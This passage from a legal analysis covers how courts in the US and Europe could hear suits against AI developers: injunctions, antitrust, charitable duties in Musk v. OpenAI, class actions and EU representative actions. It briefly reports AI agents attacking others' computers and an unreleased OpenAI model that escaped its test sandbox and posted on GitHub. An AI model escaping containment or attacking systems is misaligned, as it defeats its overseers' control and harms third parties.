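Hawaii has relaxed the rule directly. In *Akau v. Olohana* (1982), its Supreme Court let members of the public sue over blocked trails to a beach even though everyone had lost the same access. They still had to show an injury in fact and a way to avoid endless separate suits, such as a class action. Hawaii's approach would have helped Hunt answer the objection that his fears were no different from his neighbours', but not the objection that the harms were speculative.

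### Would stopping five companies be enough?

Hunt sued only OpenAI, so the judge could say that its competitors would carry on. The non-profits have answered much of that objection by suing all the leading American developers together, because the order would cover most of the companies likely to build the most capable systems first.

The injunction would not stop developers in China and elsewhere. If the most advanced of them is eight months behind, it would reach today's level of capability in eight months and could then go further, so the injunction would delay the danger but not remove it. The delay might be longer if foreign developers depend on copying American advances. New American companies could also hire the defendants' researchers, because an injunction binds only the parties and those acting with them.

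A California judge would probably consider this when weighing what the order would achieve against the enormous burden it would impose. An order against all five companies does have one advantage over an order against one, because no company would fall behind the other four by obeying. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. A joint order would relieve some of that pressure.

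### Could a judge supervise the order?

It is fairly easy to check whether a company has obeyed an order not to release a new model. Stopping it from developing anything "more capable" is much harder. The court would have to establish how capable each company's best system was on 12 November, including systems that outsiders have never seen. It would also have to decide whether a new model that writes better software but is worse at biology counts as more capable. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one, for example by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

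A limit on the computing power used in training would be simpler to verify, but a company could use more efficient methods to build a stronger model within the limit. The order about autonomous research has a similar gap, because a company could have an employee approve every experiment an AI system proposed and then say a human was directing the work.

Judges can get technical help. When the federal government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft, the court set up a committee of three experts who could inspect the company's source code, and supervision lasted until 2011. The most encouraging precedent for non-profits is a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups brought against Clearview in an Illinois state court. It ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to Edelson's *artificial intelligence*, a page by the law firm that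 represented the groups, the decree bars Clearview from offering its facial recognition products to the private market nationwide and, for five years, from operating in Illinois at all. The precedent is limited, however, because Clearview agreed to those terms and because it is much easier to check whom a company sells to than what its researchers are working on.

California judges may also abstain from hearing an unfair competition claim that would require them to set complex policy or monitor an industry. In 2007 an appeals court abstained in a suit over whether nursing homes employed enough nurses, because a state health department already regulated the homes. The AI companies will probably cite such cases. But abstention makes most sense when an agency can do the job instead, and no California agency decides whether a company may train a model. A judge might therefore keep the case but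 order something narrower, such as isolating models during tests or having outsiders check the safeguards.

### The suit against slowing down

Two months before the non-profits sued, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California because AI companies planned to slow down. Six days earlier, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging developers to slow their progress together so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

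The subscribers allege an illegal agreement between competitors that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI "could kill us all", but blames private agreements between powerful companies. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

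A subscriber who may get a slightly worse chatbot could have an easier route to court than someone who fears an epidemic, because lost money is the most familiar kind of injury and antitrust law expressly protects buyers. Safety is also a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than AI companies might hope. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding because cheap work would lead to dangerous structures.

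The subscribers' loss, however, is less certain than an ordinary overcharge. They sued within a week of the essay, when they could hardly show that any product had become worse. They must prove that the public statements amounted to an agreement, that development then slowed, and that they would otherwise have received better models for the same price. Proving this requires a forecast, as claims about human survival do.

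A buyer has a stronger case if the loss is in the past. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California found advertising about how much use the most expensive Claude plans allow "plausibly misleading" and let part of a proposed class action proceed. A customer worried about safety could try the same approach if a company promised that it tested its models under strict control. They could claim, as the shoppers did in *Kwikset*, that they would not have bought the product without that promise.

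That customer would probably have standing, but the remedy has to address the specific wrong. A judge could order the company to refund the subscription and stop making the false claim. The company could then correct its advertising and continue training the same model.

A court order to stop, if the non-profits won one, would protect the five companies from the subscribers' complaint, because obeying a judge is not an agreement between competitors. But if the companies settled with the non-profits by promising to slow down together, the subscribers could argue that the settlement was such an agreement.

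### The test cases in state court

Case A, the scoring system that overcharges five million people, is straightforward in California. A customer overcharged by $20 has lost money, and so can seek a refund and an order to stop the practice. California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that one such customer can seek an injunction to protect the public without bringing a class action, and that an arbitration clause cannot take that right away altogether. Refunds for everyone else would still require a class action. A consumer group that had spent staff time helping overcharged customers could also sue under *Aetna*, which is useful because few customers know about the overcharge.

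The San Francisco non-profits' lawsuit tests Case B, the model with a small chance of causing mass harm. California's statute lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the non-profits need not wait for the model's release. They have a realistic chance of establishing standing. It is harder to show that training a more capable model is itself unlawful or unfair, though this is easier, for them as for an attorney general, if the company's agents have already attacked other people's computers.

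In case C, the main losses fall on people not yet born, who cannot sue. *Aetna* partly solves this problem. A non-profit that already worked for future generations could have standing by counting the resources it had spent responding to a company's decision as its own loss. But it would still need a law that the company had broken, and no general American law forbids giving AI systems a role that later generations cannot take back.

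The unfair competition law would not apply if a public body made the decision. California also lets local taxpayers sue to stop illegal or wasteful public spending, even if they have suffered no harm themselves. A taxpayer could use that law to challenge an unlawful contract that hands an essential service to AI systems. If the contract was lawful and not a waste of money, its effect on people born after 2100 would not be grounds for stopping it.

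## Enforcing a developer's duty to benefit humanity

The non-profits suing in San Francisco have to find a law that a company breaks by training a more capable model. Two of the largest developers have given their critics another possible argument by committing to the public good in their founding documents. OpenAI began as a charity, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Such duties apply before anyone is hurt, and a claimant may be able to prove a breach without estimating the chance of a disaster, but very few people can enforce them.

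### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries, such as a couple's children, who can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charity usually serves a large and shifting group of people, so the attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Everyone is therefore a beneficiary, but someone who fears OpenAI's next model generally can't sue on that basis.

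California's Supreme Court let a few people besides the attorney general sue in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). Most of the college's trustees wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school, and the outvoted minority sued to stop them. The court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but it allowed trustees to sue because they are few and are responsible for running the charity. It extended the same right to anyone else with a "sufficient special interest". At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to the outvoted trustees would be a director of the non-profit who had lost a vote on safety.

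### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there. It later proposed to remove the subsidiary from the non-profit's control. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024, and California, where it has its headquarters and most of its assets, also investigated.

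Members of the public could not challenge the plan in court as beneficiaries, but they could petition the attorneys general, who could. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. A separate coalition, Not For Private Gain, lobbied the attorneys general of both states. They were free to ignore these requests.

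By the time OpenAI replied, it had already agreed to keep the non-profit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, so how much the petitions contributed is unclear. In October 2025 both states agreed not to oppose a revised plan that made the subsidiary a public benefit corporation.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments OpenAI made in return. The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one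 of its directors. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The agreement requires only two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so the others can supervise decisions they made themselves. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the structure as still contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, and identified the rule on safety decisions as the most important gain.

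California can take a dispute over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. But the only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a resident who thought the committee had ignored a dangerous model would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, brought his own suit in August 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The agreements with California and Delaware did not end his case. His lawyer said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

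Some of Musk's claims failed because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018. One concerned self-dealing, which occurs when a charity's directors approve transactions that benefit them financially. California's statute allows the attorney general to sue over self-dealing. If the attorney general is also a party, the charity itself can sue, as can a current member, director or officer, or anyone the attorney general authorises. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that neither Musk nor Shivon Zilis, another former board member, qualified. Musk had asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, for authorisation but had received no answer.

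A director who resigns in protest over safety would therefore lose the right to bring this kind of claim. Former employees have even less access. Some former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, but Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, refused because the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. They could still testify if a party called them.

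Musk had more success as a donor. OpenAI argued that donors cannot enforce a charity's purpose. American judges often consult the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by legal experts. Its 1959 edition did not let the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition does. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers relied on the newer edition because California courts generally follow it, according to FindLaw's text of the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She also found that Musk had a special interest because he had kept a right to advise on his gifts and had produced some evidence that he attached conditions to them. It did not matter that he had given the money through intermediaries or that OpenAI was a Delaware corporation.

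Few other donors could rely on this ruling. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, so someone who sent OpenAI $50 without conditions would probably have no trust to enforce. Even Musk had no formal gift agreement, only emails and conversations. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether these had created a trust, and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

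Musk also had commercial reasons to sue, because he owned xAI, a competitor. A week after the hearing on that request, he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge remarked that the offer weakened Musk's claim that a sale or transfer would cause irreparable harm. Few donors without a business interest could afford to fight OpenAI for two years, although the attorney general could.

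The case went to trial in spring 2026 on two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) explained before the trial that the jury's verdict would be only advisory and the judge would make the final decision. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit business dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). These orders would have changed who owned and ran OpenAI but not directly restricted the models it could train.

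Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue, and OpenAI argued that this period had begun by 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, according to the Daily Journal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

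Time limits make it hard to challenge a company that changes gradually. A donor who sues after the first small step may not be able to prove a breach, while one who waits for clear evidence may miss the deadline.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, complaining that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what a claimant knew and when. OpenAI could also defend its victory by arguing again that Musk lacked standing, so the ruling in favour of donors may not last.

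### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic has never been a charity, so the rules that Musk relied on do not apply to it. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit.

The people affected cannot enforce that duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth. The attorney general has no special power to sue over the balancing.

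Two percent of OpenAI would be worth $17 billion at the $850 billion that Florida's complaint gave as the company's minimum value. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in the restructuring, but it also profits from OpenAI's products. Employees who own shares could combine them to reach the 2% threshold, and some might care more about safety than the average investor. They would also know more about the company's decisions than almost anyone outside it.

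Even when stockholders meet the threshold, the test for directors is lenient. A director's balancing decision is lawful if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could read a safety team's warnings, take them seriously and release the model anyway. A board that never asked for a risk assessment might fail the test.

OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have less freedom on safety questions because they must consider only the mission when deciding them. OpenAI's non-profit must approve any change to that mission. At other public benefit corporations, stockholders can usually vote to abandon the public benefit. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped that status in 2024.

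### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to prevent investors from fully controlling its board. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They cannot order the company to stop training a model, but they can replace directors whose judgement they no longer trust.

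Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees themselves have a duty to use their powers to make the company responsibly balance its public benefit against its stockholders' interests. The trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could go to court, so its founding agreement has to give somebody else the right to enforce it. According to Anthropic, the company can do so, and so can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

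Anthropic and its stockholders are an awkward choice to enforce the trustees' duty to benefit humanity. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, the company would have little reason to sue them. Stockholders might sue trustees for being too cautious, but they have less reason to sue them for letting the company earn too much. Delaware's attorney general can enforce charitable trusts, but this trust probably does not count as charitable because it must also consider investors' profits.

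Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. That guards against trustees who misuse their power, since no public official supervises them. But investors might also be able to weaken the trust when it opposed something they wanted.

### Could these duties stop a model?

OpenAI's commitments apply most clearly to a decision to release a model. The safety committee can halt a release, but that power doesn't oblige it to do so. If the committee approved a model with a small chance of causing mass harm, as in case B, the attorney general would have to show that its members had been disloyal or careless. Courts seldom overrule directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

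OpenAI's mission does not always favour caution. Its founding documents describe a specific purpose of funding "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The directors could argue in good faith that humanity is safer if a careful developer stays ahead of careless ones. Because the charity was set up to develop AI, a court would find it hard to hold that it must stop.

It would be easier to prove a bad motive. Suppose emails showed that OpenAI's directors had cut short a safety test to gain revenue from an earlier launch. The directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits when deciding a safety issue, so the emails would be evidence of a breach even if nobody could say how dangerous the model was. Lawsuits can uncover such documents. Musk's lawyers obtained private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried about professing commitment to the non-profit: "if three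 months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A judge who found a breach would be more likely to order a proper safety review than to ban the model.

The agreement with California covers training less clearly. It mentions halting releases, but gives the committee only a general power to oversee how OpenAI develops models and an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. California could argue that a training run or an internal test is such an action. This matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes another unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bonta's suit over OpenAI's testing relies on consumer and nuisance law, so it may not settle how far the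 commitments extend.

Anthropic's duties to benefit humanity would have little effect unless its trustees or a group of large stockholders objected to a model. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with no comparable purpose to enforce.

A duty to benefit humanity adds little in case A, where a scoring system overcharges millions of people, because consumer law already gives them and the state a more precise claim. The duty is more useful in case C, where the main losses fall on people not yet born. Charities often serve future generations, and an attorney general can represent those generations without finding a living person who has been hurt. If OpenAI planned to give AI systems a role that later generations could not take back, the attorney general could argue that "all of humanity" includes those generations. OpenAI could reply that they would benefit too, and the court would have to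 decide whether OpenAI's directors had reasonable grounds to believe that.

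## Class actions and representative actions

Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400 before lawyers' fees, far more than the $20 a year that each overcharged customer loses in case A. But if one customer can sue on behalf of all five million, a lawyer who takes a quarter of one year's losses could earn $25 million, enough to justify paying for experts and years of litigation.

Legal systems pool claims in two main ways. In a class action, one or more of the injured people sue for everyone in the same position. In a representative action, an approved body such as a consumer association sues for people who are not parties to the case. Both can help people who never noticed their loss, because a court can order the company to notify its customers or pay them directly.

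A group seeking compensation usually needs members who have each suffered a loss, but European associations can avoid this requirement if they seek only an injunction.

### Class actions in the United States

A federal judge must certify a class before one person can sue on behalf of its other members. The class must be too large for all its members to join the lawsuit individually, and they must share a question of law or fact. The person suing must have a claim typical of the class and protect the other members' interests. In most claims for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The result then binds every member who has not opted out, which matters in case A because few people would fill in a form to recover $20.

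In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, so proving discrimination against one woman would not have proved it against another. A scoring system that applies one formula to everybody is easier to challenge in a class action, because an expert can test the formula once for the whole class.

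Since *TransUnion*, only class members with a concrete injury can collect damages. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people. It agreed to answer that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a case about check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without a ruling.

A contract can also rule out a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they had paid on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause that required them to arbitrate individually, although California law would have let them sue on behalf of other customers too. The company in case A could put the same clause in its terms.

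A successful class action can be expensive for an AI developer without changing what it builds. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 a book. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

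Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his side's theory that the software learned from employers' existing workforces and reproduced their biases. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The case continues on disparate impact, the theory that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

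The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Federal age discrimination law uses a "collective action", which includes only people who opt in. Judge Lin held that the applicants were similar enough to sue together despite their different qualifications, because Workday's software had allegedly made them all compete "on unequal footing".

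Defining the injury this way helps the applicants a great deal, because few of them could prove that bias cost them a particular job. Dayton's BIN 1340 cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most would have failed even if the software were perfectly fair. In 1993 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it held that building contractors could challenge a rule favouring minority-owned firms without proving that they would otherwise have won the work.

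Workday also warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." But she was applying a lenient standard, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". The only immediate effect of her order was to let Mobley contact other applicants.

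The next stage is more demanding. On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify classes. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability, and that Workday thinks they would include millions of people. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. Meanwhile, she has let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

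Workday's best argument resembles the one that won in *Dukes*. Workday says that the three features in dispute came from two different companies, were trained on different data, and work only if an employer switches them on and configures them. If so, there may be no single system for an expert to test. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective, and that the applicants' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it.

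Workday also makes a weaker point, that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But when most applications fail anyway, an applicant would hardly notice if software cut the chance of an offer from 8% to 6%. Only statistics on many applicants could reveal such a difference, and few applicants could afford to gather them alone.

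### The European Union's Representative Actions Directive

In the European Union, an approved body can sue without first finding an injured customer. The Representative Actions Directive (Directive 2020/1828), which member states have had to apply since June 2023, covers companies that break any of the EU laws listed in its annex. To sue in another member state, a body needs its home state to designate it as a "qualified entity". It must be non-profit, have worked publicly for consumers for at least a year, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the suit, such as a litigation funder. Member states may set different conditions for domestic suits.

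A qualified entity can seek an injunction, compensation or both, as MediaLaws' *TikTok and X faces class action suit* explains. To get an injunction under the directive, it does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or asked for help, or that the company was careless. An injunction is meant to make the company obey the law in future, so the judge needs to know what the company is doing and whether that is unlawful. The directive also covers breaches that "may harm" consumers' collective interests, so harm need not have occurred yet.

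A court order can change how an algorithm works. In March 2026 a Bavarian court ordered TikTok to give German users an easy way to stop it from choosing videos based on their personal data, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*.

### Adding the AI Act to the list

The AI Act amends the EU's Representative Actions Directive so that, from 2 August 2026, the directive covers breaches of the Act. A consumer association can then ask a judge to stop a breach, whereas if it complains to a regulator, the regulator decides what to do.

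The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, temporarily reduced what associations can enforce. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The December 2027 date covers systems that assess job applicants or borrowers. The Act's duties for general-purpose models and its bans already apply, including a ban on apps that generate sexual images of people without consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

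At least one organisation relied on the AI Act before the Act joined the list of EU laws enforceable through representative actions. In February 2025, days after the Act's first bans took effect, the Dutch Foundation for Market Information Research (SOMI) sued TikTok and X in Germany. In *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), SOMI's lawyers, Spirit Legal, accuse TikTok of breaking the ban on manipulative AI by using addictive design on young people. No court appears to have ruled on this claim yet.

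The ban covers AI that distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or a "group of persons". SOMI could argue that a small effect on each of millions of teenagers is significant harm to the group. TikTok could reply that the ban applies only if at least some individuals suffer serious harm. Which reading prevails will largely determine how useful the ban is against diffuse harm.

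### The attempt to stop Meta's training

On 12 May 2025 the consumer centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an immediate injunction to stop Meta from training its AI models on material that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced on 14 April that the training would start on 27 May. The centre asked for a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction.

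The judges accepted that the consumer centre, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, could bring the case before training began and without any user claiming a loss. But on 23 May they rejected its request, in a judgment the centre has published. EU data protection law lets a company use personal data for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The judges found that Meta probably met this test because the posts were already public, it was removing some identifying details, and users had about six weeks to object.

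The judges acknowledged some weaknesses in these protections. People mentioned in somebody else's post cannot object, and Meta could only partly delete data from a trained model. The judges had made only a summary review, so a full trial could have ended differently.

The centre also relied on a law that forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The judges thought this covered deliberately linking one person's Facebook data with their Instagram data, but not mixing millions of partly anonymised posts in a training set.

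Their treatment of future harm matters for case B. They considered only what training would do to people's privacy, and left out disinformation, manipulation and other damage that the finished model might cause. They wrote that such damage was not yet foreseeable enough and that people could sue over it separately. By that reasoning, an association can object to the data that goes into a model but must wait to object to what the model might do. Waiting is reasonable for disinformation, which courts can deal with as it appears, but it would be a poor response to a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

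A Dutch foundation applied to another German court on 27 June, a month after the training had started. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) refused the application as no longer urgent, because the foundation had known about the plan since April and could have applied before 27 May. Meta had also denied that the foundation was really non-profit, but the court did not need to decide that.

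An association that wants an emergency order in Germany has to act within weeks of an announcement. Meta had to tell users about its plan because it was going to train on their data. A frontier developer that trains on other material may announce nothing, so associations may learn about the model only after the company has built it.

### Compensation in Germany, the Netherlands and England

European courts disagree about whether they can compensate a large group without examining each member's case. SOMI's suit against X sought at least €750 for each user in Germany, partly because of a flaw that allegedly let people link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses. Spirit Legal estimated that there were 11 million users, which would bring the total to more than €8 billion.

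The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the suit on 30 April 2026. *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies on defending such cases, explains that Germany pools only claims of essentially the same kind. An administrator later distributes the money without assessing each person's harm. The Berlin judges held that privacy harm varies too much to be handled this way, because it depends on how sensitive the data was, whether anyone misused it and how distressed the user became. They would not award even a minimum sum to everyone. SOMI can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

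Dutch law is more permissive. Since 2020, a foundation or association has been able to claim damages for a whole group, including every member in the Netherlands who does not opt out. The organisation must be non-profit and well run, represent enough of the people affected, and show that the case is closely connected to the Netherlands. In October 2025, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that such a claim can cover non-financial harm from a privacy breach. It also confirmed the SOMI foundation's standing to sue TikTok, according to MLex's *TikTok privacy case advances as Dutch court backs SOMI foundation*. Organisations with purely idealistic aims face looser requirements if they do not seek damages.

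English law is closer to German law. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose web browsing it had secretly tracked. He proposed damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. English procedure lets one person sue on behalf of others who have the "same interest", but the UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. It held that the data protection statute then in force compensated people for financial loss or distress, not for losing control of their data, and that Lloyd had not tried to prove what happened to any individual.

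The judges suggested that Lloyd could instead have asked for a ruling that Google broke the law, and individual users could then have claimed damages. But nobody would have funded the first stage, because it would have produced no money. The Court of Appeal followed *Lloyd* in 2024, when it rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to Google's AI company DeepMind.

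England makes an exception for competition cases, where one person can sue on behalf of everyone who has not opted out. That could help in case A if the company had abused a dominant position in its market.

### New product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

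These rules would help people physically injured by an AI system, and qualified entities can pool such claims. They do little for diffuse losses, because the directive covers only death, injury to body or mind, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Overcharging, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves, and neither does the risk of future injury.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's or user's fault had caused what the system did. It would also have been added to the list of laws that can be enforced through representative actions. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

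Claimants with financial losses therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law. The withdrawn proposal would have made it easier for them to show how a hidden scoring system had affected them, but it would not have helped anyone sue before suffering damage.

### The test cases

Case A suits pooled claims because the loss is financial and a formula can measure it. If the system adds 2% to the price for everyone with a certain score, each of those customers is owed that 2%. This avoids most of the difficulty in the Berlin case, where the judges thought they would have to assess each user's distress. EU law also requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decisions to personalise a price. A qualified entity could get an injunction for a breach of that rule without calculating any loss, but the company could then disclose the practice and keep charging the same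 prices.

Nobody can get compensation in case B, where a model has a small chance of causing mass harm, until someone has suffered a loss. A European injunction is more promising, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". An association could ask a court to stop a company from offering a model whose risks the company had not properly assessed.

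The developer would have at least two good replies. First, the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties. The Cologne judges rejected a similar objection under the law on large platforms, but that law expressly provides for representative actions, while the AI Act only adds itself to the directive's list. Second, the duties protect the public in general. In the TikTok case, OLG Bamberg's *Endurteil v. 18.03.2026* (2026) treated a rule on reporting illegal content as consumer protection because it did more than benefit consumers incidentally. A duty to prevent epidemics might not pass that test. An association would also struggle to stop the training itself, because the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market.

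In case C, most of the people who will lose are not yet born, so they cannot join a class or receive a notice. The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this problem in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), when it rejected an asbestos settlement that covered both people who were already ill and people who might fall ill decades later. The sick wanted generous payments at once, while the others needed the money to last, so the same representatives could not bargain fairly for both. Future generations would be in an even weaker position if living claimants settled a case over AI. European product liability also expires, normally ten years after the product reaches the market and at the latest after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

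## Associations before European courts

A European consumer association can sue an AI developer for breaking consumer law. If a danger falls outside consumer law, an association usually has to sue a public body for acting unlawfully or failing to protect people. It can try to bring the case before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the European Union's courts in Luxembourg or its own country's courts. Standing is fairly easy to establish in some national courts and almost impossible in Luxembourg.

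### Victim status in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that one of 46 states has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It doesn't hear complaints against companies, but the Convention also obliges states to protect people from what companies do, so a person can complain that a state regulated a company too weakly. The father and son in *Tătar*, for example, complained about Romania rather than the company that ran the gold mine.

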